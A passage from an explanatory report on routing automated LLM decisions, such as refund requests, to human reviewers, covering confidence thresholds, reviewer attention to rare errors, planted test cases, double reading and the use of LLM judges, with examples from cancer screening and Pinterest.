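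With a 90% guarantee for each step, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. In the main test, with ten texts to choose from, the strongest judge agreed with people only 54% to 60% of the time when it answered every case. Under the two-step method, it answered 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the data set, and reached 81% agreement in at least 95% of runs. With the same score but no shortlist, it answered 50% to 58% of cases and reached the target in 72% to 79% of runs. Li and colleagues used about 1,500 labelled cases for each test, three times as many as Jung and colleagues.

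They blame the one-step method's failures on the disorderly relation between scores and agreement. That is an odd explanation for such frequent failures because, by the argument above, testing thresholds in a fixed order should keep the guarantee even when the relation is disorderly, and the usual result would be low coverage. Some runs will miss the target by chance because the test set is a sample, but in one series the method succeeded only half the time. The shortlist clearly helped in these experiments, but the reason is less certain.

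A shortlist also helps the person who gets an escalated case. A reviewer can choose faster from three likely departments than from all twenty.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The retailer's 2% limit applies to all automatic decisions together, so the model can meet it while doing much worse on a small group such as the Polish requests. The limit is also based on agreement with the people who labelled the sample, so if they all misread the refund policy, the software can meet the limit by repeating their mistake. And one labelled sample in ten may be misleading enough to produce a threshold that doesn't meet the limit.

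A strict error limit requires many labels. The retailer needs about 460 checked requests above the threshold, with no errors, to show with 90% confidence that at most 0.5% of automatic decisions are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.4%, a sample of that size will contain no errors only about one time in six.

The most fragile assumption in both methods is that the labelled and future cases are random draws from the same source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may weaken when topics or prompts change, and the mathematics doesn't limit how much. If the retailer sets its threshold in March and starts selling phones in April, the tripling of high-confidence errors in the earlier example would raise the error rate of its automatic decisions to 3%, above the 2% limit. The software would still apply the March threshold.

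The retailer can't use its reviewers' daily rulings to correct the threshold, because they only cover low-scoring requests. It needs new labels for high-scoring requests, which it can get by having people review a random sample of automatic decisions. It should also repeat the procedure whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the output format.

### When there are too few reviewers

The retailer can use the cost rule to decide how many people to hire. On a given day the number of reviewers is fixed, and somebody has to choose which cases they read. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue for ranking cases by the reviewer's ability to fix an error as well as the chance of one. They multiply the chance of error by the ease of correction and the harm, and divide by the cost of the review.

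For example, suppose the decision on one refund request has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the only photograph is so dark that a reviewer could settle just one such case in ten. The decision on another has a 12% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer could settle nine such cases in ten by checking the order database. The chance that review catches an error is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the first and 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108 for the second. If errors in both would do equal harm and both cost the same to review, the reviewer should start with the second.

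Park and colleagues built a test from 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and half contained an error the researchers had planted, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. Only 144 answers (20%) could be reviewed. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value, but about 43 of the errors selected by risk were correctable, compared with 102 of those selected by review value. After the corrections, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

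This result partly follows from the design. The researchers decided in advance which kinds of error are easy to correct, and their test counted largely the same kinds as correctable. No human reviewer took part. When the researchers raised their estimates of how easy errors are to correct by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The test also gave no credit for stopping an answer that the reviewer couldn't correct, although a retailer can always hold back a letter.

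But when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the new ranking left more harm uncorrected than ranking by risk did, and reviewers saw none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. A retailer that follows this advice too closely will have its reviewers fixing wrong prices while the difficult and serious cases wait. It would be better to take the dark photographs out of the reviewers' queue and have the software request new ones.

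### Ranking cases by earlier rulings

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used reviewers' past rulings, instead of the model's own confidence, to find where the model goes wrong. Cancer researchers need to know how many lines of therapy, or distinct stages of treatment, a patient has had. Each time the drugs change, someone must decide whether a new line has begun. A patient who stops and later resumes the same drugs may have taken a break from treatment or may have relapsed, and the record often doesn't state which.

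The researchers had GPT-5-mini make this decision for 780 treatment changes in 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already judged every change, and the model disagreed with them on 56. Its stated confidence did little to identify these cases because it rated 96% of its decisions 8 or more out of 10. The type of change was more informative. Switches to a different drug class made up 62.6% of the changes but only 5.4% of the errors, while changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of the changes but 34% of the errors.

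Their method therefore groups similar changes and learns from the rulings in each group. Say clinicians have ruled on ten changes of one type and found a new line in nine. The model had said "new line" six times, always correctly, and "same line" four times, wrongly in three of them. The software starts with an estimate from the overall pattern. It adds one to the nine and two to the ten, which makes 10 ÷ 12, so a further "same line" has about an 83% chance of being wrong. It counts this estimate as four extra rulings and combines it with the actual ones:

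(3 + 4 × 0.83) ÷ (4 + 4) = 79%

The same calculation gives (0 + 4 × 0.17) ÷ (6 + 4), or about 7%, for a further "new line". A type that nobody has ruled on yet starts at 50%. For each patient, the software multiplies together the chances that each decision is right, then sends clinicians the cases of the patients with the lowest results. After each batch, it updates the estimates and adds the new rulings to the model's prompt as precedents.

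Oni and colleagues simulated this on 100 groups of 100 patients, with seven patients in each batch. They measured how many patients the clinicians had to review before unreviewed patients with at least one mistake made up no more than 5% of the group:

| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Earlier rulings | 44.6% |
| Only patients with a wrong decision | 29.8% |

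The last row is the best possible result and requires knowing all the errors in advance.

However, a hospital or drug company wouldn't know when the error rate had fallen to 5%, so it would have to rely on the software's own estimate, which adds up the chances of error for the remaining patients. Chow showed in 1970 that an engineer can calculate the error rate without identifying any errors if the probabilities are correct. Here the estimate was too high. When it fell to 5%, the true figure was 2.1%, and clinicians had typically reviewed 56% of the patients. In practice, then, they could stop after reading somewhat more than half of the records. When the estimate used the model's stated confidence, it didn't fall to 5% until they had read 84%.

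The study covers one disease and takes the clinicians' rulings as correct, although these cases are hard because the record is ambiguous. The method should carry over to refunds more easily than the numerical results. The retailer could group requests by shop, product and reason, and count how often reviewers overturn "refuse" in each group. Once reviewers had seen a few receipts from the shop with the faulty till, its receipts would get a high estimated chance of error, even if the model's confidence was high. But the method stops sending cases from groups with a good record, so reviewers may miss errors caused by a new till at a shop in one of those groups.

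### While a case waits

The software needs instructions for what to do while a case awaits review. For a refund, it can leave the request pending and tell the customer that a person will answer by Thursday. The retailer should include the cost of this delay in the cost of a review. If a day's delay costs 1 in goodwill, a review costs 3 instead of 2, and the confidence threshold, assuming a perfect reviewer, falls from 96% to 94%.

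In other cases, delay has the same effect as a decision. A post left up while it awaits review can spread, and one that the software hides may be worthless by the time a moderator restores it. The dismissed employee in Strydom's example has ten days left to raise a claim, so a two-week queue would do as much damage as a wrong refusal. The company has to order such a queue by deadline and decide beforehand what the software does if no reviewer reaches a case in time.

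Ten reviewers who can each check 100 cases a day have no spare time if 1,000 cases arrive daily. If 1,200 arrive on Monday and 1,000 on every other day, the reviewers will still be 200 cases behind on Friday. An eleventh reviewer would clear the backlog by Wednesday. A retailer that expects its volume to vary needs either more reviewers than an average day requires or a rule for which cases to leave unreviewed.

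When the queue is full, the easiest fix is to lower the threshold so that the software decides more cases alone. Suppose 2,000 low-confidence requests arrive after a holiday and the software decides 1,000 of them. At the usual error rate of 11%, that's another 110 errors. The reviewers' figures will look normal because they still check the same number of cases. If the retailer does this at all, the program should log the temporary threshold and mark the affected decisions so that reviewers can check them in a quieter week.

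For cheap goods, it is better to approve doubtful refund requests without review. If a quarter of these requests don't deserve a refund, approving one for an item that costs 6 loses 1.50 on average, less than the 2 that a review costs. By this calculation, the retailer should approve all doubtful requests below a price of 8, even when its reviewers have time. It would have to watch for customers who learn about the limit and claim refunds for many small items.

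A reviewer who sees only the same creased receipt as the model can do little except guess, so the screen should also show the card payment, the customer's earlier orders and the relevant paragraph of the refund policy. It should give the reason the case was referred, such as "purchase date unreadable" or "refund above 500", because each requires a different check. A button that asks the customer for a new photograph serves the same purpose as the rescan in Chow's character readers. Reviewers should record a reason from a fixed list with every ruling, because the retailer needs a way to group past rulings in order to learn from them, as Oni and colleagues did. It is less clear whether the screen should show the model's answer before the reviewer decides, because people tend to accept it.

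### Triggers outside the model's control

When cases are escalated by confidence score, the model's own output helps determine when a person checks it. Strydom raises this problem about an assistant that answers enquiries for law firms. Its supplier promised that the assistant would stop whenever a matter fell outside its role, but it can stop only if it detects this, and it may well fail to do so if it misinterprets what the caller says. The retailer has the same problem whenever its model is confident but wrong, because those cases are not escalated.

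Strydom's answer is to add stopping points that the tool doesn't control. A mention of dismissal, a deadline or signs of distress should send an enquiry to a person, and so should every rejection. The retailer could use these:

| Trigger | Where the information comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above 500 | Order database | Errors on cheaper goods |
| Every refusal | The label that the code acts on | All false approvals |
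| Product on sale for less than 30 days | Product catalogue | New problems with old products |
| Words such as "hospital" or "carer" | A word search in the message | Vulnerable customers who use other words |

These triggers differ in how much they depend on the model. The first and third use records that the model can't affect. The second depends on the model's label, but the model can't refuse anyone without setting it off. The last is the weakest because word searches miss a lot, and if the retailer uses a language model to look for signs of distress instead, the trigger again depends on a model to notice the problem. Strydom's own examples share this weakness if the same assistant has to understand that a caller is talking about a dismissal.

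Fixed triggers can be expensive because they ignore how likely an error is. If the model refuses 2,000 requests a day and 120 of the refusals are wrong, reviewing every refusal takes 20 people. This is still worthwhile under the cost rule, since the 6% error rate is above the 4% limit for perfect reviewers. With 5,000 refusals and the same 120 errors, the rate would be 2.4%, and reviewing every refusal would lose the retailer money if each error costs 50. The retailer might review them all anyway if it thinks a person should look before it turns a customer away, but it should then budget for 50 reviewers and not expect savings to pay for them.

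Most companies will need both thresholds and triggers. A threshold catches ordinary requests on which the model has low confidence, and a trigger catches requests where a confident mistake would be serious. Neither catches a confident but wrong approval of a request involving a 40-euro kettle that has been on sale for years. If random checks of the automatic decisions reveal several such errors that share a feature, such as a product or a phrase in the message, the retailer can make that feature a new trigger.

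## How reliable are human reviewers, and what keeps them attentive?

The retailer's reviewers do two jobs that look the same on screen, but they make mistakes in each for different reasons. In the escalation queue, where the model is wrong in 11 of every 100 cases, reviewers make mistakes mostly because the cases are hard. In a random sample, the model is wrong in two of every 100 cases and most of the other 98 are easy, so inattention is the greater danger. A reviewer who clicks "correct" on every sampled case without opening a photograph will be right 98% of the time, and the retailer will conclude that its model makes no mistakes.

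### What reviewers' mistakes do to the error rate

Let r be the share of the model's errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly faults. (In the previous section, r was the cost of a review.) The error rate that comes out of a sample review is then, on average:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 2%, r = 80% and f = 1%, this is 1.6% + 0.98%, or about 2.6%. The two kinds of mistake pull in opposite directions, but f applies to 98% of the decisions and r to only 2%, so a small change in f matters a great deal:

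| Errors caught (r) | Correct decisions faulted (f) | Measured rate when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the reviewers miss half of the errors, but the measured rate happens to be right. The retailer therefore can't judge its reviewers by whether the rate they measure looks plausible.

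If it knows r and f, it can turn the formula round:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this is (2.58% − 1%) ÷ 0.79, which recovers the original 2%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose the retailer estimates f by giving reviewers 300 decisions it knows are correct, and they mark three as wrong. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The corrected error rate is 2.8% at the lower end of that interval and falls to an impossible value, slightly below zero, at the upper end.

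Removing the false accusations is easier than estimating their number. In a sample of 200, the reviewer faults about five decisions. Three are real errors and two are the reviewer's own mistakes. A more experienced colleague can check those five in a few minutes. If the colleague clears the two correct decisions, the measured error rate drops to 1.6%, and the retailer only has to divide by r, the share of real errors that reviewers catch. It can estimate r by hiding known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 hidden errors, the interval for r is about 71% to 87%, which puts the true error rate between 1.8% and 2.3%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample.

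### Rare errors are easier to miss

Most psychological studies of how people search for rare things have used pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Detection may fall much further for the very rarest items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund request that mentions an electric shock, at one in 10,000 (0.01%), falls in the rarer group.

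Expertise does not seem to keep people from missing rare problems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Normally about 0.3% of cases showed cancer, and the added cases raised this only to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

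The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists would, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well as before, but they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, close to the error rate in the retailer's random sample.

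Other researchers mainly blame mind wandering for missed rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but a rested reviewer who has learned that errors are rare will still accept the software's decision when in doubt.

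However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Most refund decisions are easy too, so reviewers would probably catch nearly all the obvious errors, such as a refusal to refund a kettle that is visibly broken in two, but miss the doubtful ones.

### Could reviewers become too strict instead?

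Checking a refund is closer to sorting items into "right" and "wrong" than to searching for a small object in a crowded picture. In sorting tasks, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people judged items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out.

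A refund reviewer who meets hardly any real errors might therefore start to fault borderline approvals that would have passed in the first week. That would raise f in the formula, whereas in the mammogram study r fell. Both could happen to the same reviewer, and the retailer could not tell from the measured error rate whether f or r had changed. To find out, it has to test its reviewers on a mix of decisions known to be right and decisions known to be wrong.

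Feedback seems to influence whether people become stricter or looser about what they report. In the sorting experiments, people who were told after every item whether they were right became stricter, and people who were told nothing became looser. In the picture searches, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there". Caruso and colleagues think that people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing come to expect nothing. So a screen that tells reviewers they were right about each of the 98 ordinary cases in a sample may do harm. It is unclear whether a weekly summary has the same effect, because all the evidence on delayed feedback comes from one publication.

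Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them. An eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not reduce the effect, and neither did splitting the picture in half. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate it. Video recording improved people's detection overall, but they still missed more of the rare targets.

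### Agreeing with the machine

When errors are rare, people expect none. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, depends instead on the reviewer seeing the machine's decision. In an experiment on medical questions by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw unhedged answers from an unreliable AI search engine did worse than people who worked without AI. A refund model that is right 98% of the time would rarely mislead a reviewer, but the reviewer's job is to find its few errors.

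Reviewers may miss more errors when a system has a good record. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which the use of systems designed for quick results, especially those that gave direct answers, was associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. The article gives no numbers, so a company can't use it to estimate how quickly its reviewers will get worse at catching errors.

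Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI which found that explanations from the model reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. For a refund, a highlighted delivery date next to the 30-day rule meets the first condition, while three paragraphs of reasoning about the retailer's policy do not.

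People also reject correct advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) covers 1,760 observations in which a radiologist read mammograms after an AI system had read them. The radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly marked the other 13, and the radiologists dismissed those marks. The counts alone don't show whether the radiologists missed the 32 because they trusted the AI when it marked nothing or because those cancers were hard for anyone to see.

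### What cervical screening found out about checking negatives

Laboratories that examine cervical smears have checked samples of their own work for decades. A screener looks at cells under a microscope for changes that could turn into cancer. If the screener misses them, the woman gets a reassuring letter and, like a customer who believes a mistaken refusal, has no reason to complain.

American federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that their screeners called negative. The laboratory selects these cases at random, includes some from women with a higher risk of cancer, and must finish re-examining them before it reports the results. Screeners should not know which slides a colleague will re-examine, so they can't take extra care with only those.

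A sample review depends on reviewers noticing the errors in the sample. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that analyses smears. Counting even the mildest grade of abnormality, people doing routine rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. They found 11 abnormal slides, which implies that they missed about 30 others. At the next grade up they found none, though there were few to find.

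When rescreeners also miss abnormal slides, a laboratory underestimates its own miss rate. In a hypothetical laboratory, screeners receive 10,000 slides, 500 of them abnormal, and miss 100 of the abnormal ones, a miss rate of 20%. A random 10% of the slides they called negative contains about ten of the missed slides. Rescreeners who catch 27% of those will find two or three, so the laboratory estimates that it missed about 27 slides in all and reports a miss rate of 6%. Real laboratories had the same problem. Most American laboratories that measured themselves by rescreening reported catching well over 95% of abnormalities, while large blinded studies put the true figure for ordinary smears at about 80%.

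The second look is much worse than the first because the first screener has already removed the easy cases. In the invented laboratory, abnormal slides make up 5% of the original pile but only about 1% of the slides marked negative, and those are the ones a trained person has already missed. The same thing happens when the retailer samples its high-confidence decisions, since the easy errors may already be in the escalation queue.

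Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories can't use routine rescreening to calculate how often the first screening fails. The calculation requires dividing by r, the share of missed abnormal slides that rescreeners catch when they see them, and a laboratory doesn't know its r. The result would also depend heavily on chance. With an r of 27% and a 10% sample, each abnormal slide found represents 37, so a single chance find changes the result a lot.

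Human rescreening reduced the laboratory's miss rate by less than 1%. With a 10% sample, even a perfect reviewer could have caught only a tenth of the missed slides. The machine did better as a rescreener, missing 34% and finding 80 abnormal slides. Those figures come from a trial of the machine itself, and whether machines are good at reviewing other machines is a separate question.

Welsh laboratories instead took a quick second look at every slide that the first screener had called negative or inadequate, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020). British experts had recommended this method, with about 60 seconds per slide, and studies had found it as good at preventing missed disease as fully re-examining 10% of slides. All Welsh laboratories used it by 1999, but the time they spent on each slide varied until the national programme standardised it. At least two laboratories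 mixed in slides with known abnormalities to test whether the quick look caught them.

A 60-second review of every smear is meant to correct errors in the first screening. But British standards also used its results to calculate how many abnormalities the first screening had caught. This created a perverse incentive, because the first screeners looked better when the quick reviewers noticed fewer missed slides. The 2013 edition of the standards no longer required the figure. Some of the measures that replaced it, such as the number of women a laboratory refers for each serious lesion that doctors confirm, depend on biopsies. These measures can't count missed disease, because a woman with a wrongly negative smear does not get a biopsy.

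One way to correct the arithmetic is to estimate r from routine work, by taking the quick look before the full screening instead of after it. The full screening then shows how many abnormalities the quick look missed. From October 2012, Welsh laboratories also used a machine to analyse images of the slides, and some slides that it classed as negative no longer needed a manual check. Those results became unread decisions, and anyone reviewing a sample of them would face the difficulty that Renshaw and colleagues measured.

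### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

The retailer can hide the model's decision until the reviewer has chosen "approve" or "refuse", so the reviewer has no answer to copy. The plaintiffs' reviewers in the earplug lawsuits had no answer to copy either.

Hiding the model's decision also changes the reviewer's task. When the decision is visible, the reviewer has to notice the two in 100 that are wrong. When it is hidden, the reviewer decides each request afresh, and the program finds the errors by comparing the two labels. If the model refuses 2,000 of the day's 10,000 requests, roughly 20 in 100 deserve a refusal, so both approvals and refusals are common. This ought to weaken the rarity effect, but the visual-search experiments did not test it, so the retailer should measure r with and without the model's decision on the screen.

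The method is slower, because deciding takes longer than confirming. It also creates more false alarms, since every mistake by the reviewer shows up as a disagreement with the model. If reviewers make mistakes on 2% of the cases that the model got right, a sample of 200 will produce about seven disagreements, four of them the reviewer's mistakes. Someone has to settle all seven before any are counted as errors.

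For escalated cases, the screen can still give the reason for the referral, as long as it leaves out the model's leaning towards "refuse".

### Planting known errors

Airport security already plants errors on a large scale. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

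Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for mammography. To plant cases in their study, they had to invent names and record numbers, attach a suitable medical history and keep the cases out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was part of the study. The retailer would also have to ensure that planted refunds don't result in a payment or a letter.

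A few planted cases are enough to measure reviewers' attention, but they probably don't improve it. The mammogram study added cases so slowly that cancers remained rare, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. Becker and colleagues planted far more targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Ts appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. One version added 50 displays with a T, scattered among the rest and followed by feedback. In that version, students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. But the added displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in its random sample, the retailer would have to plant about 31 errors for every 100 real cases, and checking them would take nearly a quarter of its reviewers' time.

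The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, T and O. When all the planted displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed a likely reason: people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. A further experiment suggested that planting helps because it makes targets seem more common, not because it gives people feedback.

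If the retailer plants only refusals based on misread dates, its reviewers may get good at spotting those and still miss errors involving damaged phones. It would do better to reuse a mixture of real errors from past reviews. If it reverses the label on an easy request, anyone can see the error, and the estimate of r will be too high. Even a good mixture can't include kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

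Reviewers should know that some cases are tests. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case as it came up. If the programme were kept secret, a team of ten would soon find out and might reasonably resent it.

### Two reviewers and a third for disagreements

BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third when they disagree. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but they seldom are. Neither reviewer can judge an unreadable photograph, and Wolfe's group found that when one person missed a rare target, a second person tended to miss it too.

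Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cases. One arrangement copied the Victorian system, with targets in 4% of images. In the other, a single person read each image, and the time saved went into extra images that all contained a target, raising the share to 44%. People in the second arrangement took longer to answer "absent" (22.8 seconds on average, against 13.5) and probably found more targets, but they probably also raised more false alarms. A second experiment, with blurred discs that imitated tumours, gave much the same result.

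Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend their method for a clinical trial but concluded that they could not. Only 14 people, none of them radiologists, did the initial searching in each experiment, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest advantage either way. The retailer's choice may depend less on accuracy than on what else it needs. Planted errors let it estimate r, while a second reviewer provides better reference answers. Disagreements between the two reviewers also often show where the refund policy is unclear.

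Double review can also provide an estimate of r if the reviewers don't see each other's answers. Suppose two people read the same 2,000 decisions. After a colleague settles their disagreements, the first has found 32 errors and the second 30, including 24 that both found. The first reviewer therefore caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If their misses are independent, the total number of errors is about 32 × 30 ÷ 24 = 40, two more than the 38 they found between them. But if both misread the same clause of the policy, the estimate will leave out the errors that result, as it would for a mistake like the spread-out wages in Michigan.

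The retailer could have a second person read 20 of each day's 100 sampled cases, chosen at random after the first person has finished, and send any decision a reviewer faults to a third person. Reading every case twice would halve the number its reviewers can cover.

### Workload and the freedom to disagree

The national limit for smear screeners in the United States is 100 slides a day, including slides they read as part of the 10% check, according to *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening*. The limit rises to 200 when a machine selects 22 areas of each slide for the screener to look at (Lane, 2011, *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*). The higher limit makes sense only if the machine has found the right areas. A retailer whose software highlights the relevant line of a receipt might likewise expect reviewers to work twice as fast, but they would then miss any error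 outside the highlighted line.

A limit on the daily workload prevents the most obvious kind of rushing, but having one doesn't show that 100 is a safe number. For refunds, the retailer would have to find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in the morning with how many they catch late in the day.

Too little practice may also be a problem. The Welsh programme set a minimum number of slides for staff to read each year, and Castanon reports concern that staff will lose their skill as serious abnormalities become rarer. The retailer could rotate its staff between the random sample, where an error turns up about twice a day, and the escalation queue, where they see eleven errors in every 100 cases.

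Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the model without being penalized. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and the approval of superiors can make it rational for an employee to defer to a system. The retailer could create this problem with an ordinary performance target. If it praises reviewers for agreeing with the model, they can get a perfect score by confirming every decision without opening a case. If it rewards them for each error they find, some will start marking correct decisions as wrong. A target of 100 cases a day with no allowance for difficult ones also encourages agreement, since overturning a refusal means writing a reason and perhaps calling a shop, while confirming it takes one click.

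Part of that difference disappears if reviewers also have to record a reason when they confirm a decision. Managers can judge reviewers by how they handle planted cases, as long as some of these are correct decisions that look suspicious. When a reviewer overturns the model's decision and a colleague later decides the model was right, the retailer should treat the case as a dispute about evidence or policy, because a reviewer who is reprimanded will probably let the next doubtful refusal stand.

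## Can a second model do the reviewing?

The retailer could give the checking to an LLM judge. This is a second language model that receives the same message, photograph and policy as the first, along with the first model's decision, and assesses whether that decision was right. A judge doesn't lose concentration when 98 cases in 100 are fine. In the trial of smear tests, a machine was also better than people at catching what the first screening had missed. But a judge makes mistakes too, and may make the same ones as the model it checks.

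### What a judge costs and what it could catch

Using language models as judges is very cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, lower-priced language models make 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and exam answers. The whole set cost between about $2 and $20, depending on the model. At the retailer's rate of 100 reviews a day, one person would need ten weeks to make that many judgements.

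At that price, a judge can check every decision. Suppose the retailer's judge flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. It would flag 160 of the day's 200 errors and 98 correct decisions, for a total of 258 flags. Three reviewers could check them all, and 62% of the flagged decisions would be wrong. Escalating low-confidence requests, by contrast, takes ten reviewers and catches at most 110 errors.

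Even a much worse judge could be useful in this role. If it caught only half of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct decisions, 17% of its 590 flags would be real errors, still well above the 4% at which a review is worthwhile. There is good reason, then, to use a judge to choose which decisions people review, but it is harder to justify using its flags to measure the error rate or replacing the human reviewers with it.

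### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, a site where people collect and share pictures, has used a language model every day for over a year to estimate what share of all views went to content that broke a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which they built at the company, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

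Each day, software draws a random sample of the posts that people saw. Posts with many views or a high risk score are more likely to be drawn, and weighting the estimate corrects for this. A language model receives each sampled post and a policy description that experts have checked, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence score. The labels don't cause any posts to be removed.

People check the labelling model at several points. Before a new measurement starts, experts decide the right answers for a "gold set" of posts, and the model's results must come close enough to a majority vote of three human reviewers. After that, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the company periodically retests the model on a refreshed gold set.

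Dobi and colleagues report that labelling became about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than with human reviewers alone, at comparable quality. Pinterest used to measure violation rates monthly or quarterly and now measures them daily. These are the company's own figures, and it keeps the rates secret, so outsiders can't check the estimates' accuracy.

The comparison with people is more detailed. The table shows how several labellers differed, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer who was not an expert. The experts' labels count as correct:

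| Labeller | Violations found, policy A | False alarms, policy A | Violations found, policy B | False alarms, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three model answers, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

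The three-model vote performed similarly to one human reviewer on policy B. On policy A, it missed more violations but raised fewer false alarms. Three people voting found more violations than one person on both policies, with fewer false alarms, so a single reviewer is a fairly low standard for a model to match. The models also differ so much that switching models could look like a change in what users post.

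### Why false alarms dominate when violations are rare

Suppose 1,000 of a million views, or 0.1%, go to forbidden content. A model that catches every violation but also flags 0.1% of the permitted views will report 1,000 real violations and 999 false ones. Its estimate is about 0.2%, twice the true rate, and about half of its flags are wrong. If it raised no false alarms but missed a tenth of the violations, its estimate would be 0.09%, only a tenth too low.

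The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers who wrongly fault correct decisions, but the imbalance at Pinterest is more extreme. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. They also distrust any sudden rise in the measured rate, so software has the model label the same posts again, and experts examine the flagged posts that affect the estimate most. Most false alarms turn out to be borderline material, so even an inflated figure partly reflects what users see.

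Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected estimate on its internal dashboards. As a rule of thumb, it applies a correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. For a measured rate of 0.2%, that threshold is 0.02%. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 15,000 permitted posts and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the model's false-alarm rate was below the threshold. Rare violations can therefore require a lot of human checking even when a model does nearly all the labelling.

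### High agreement with people is not enough

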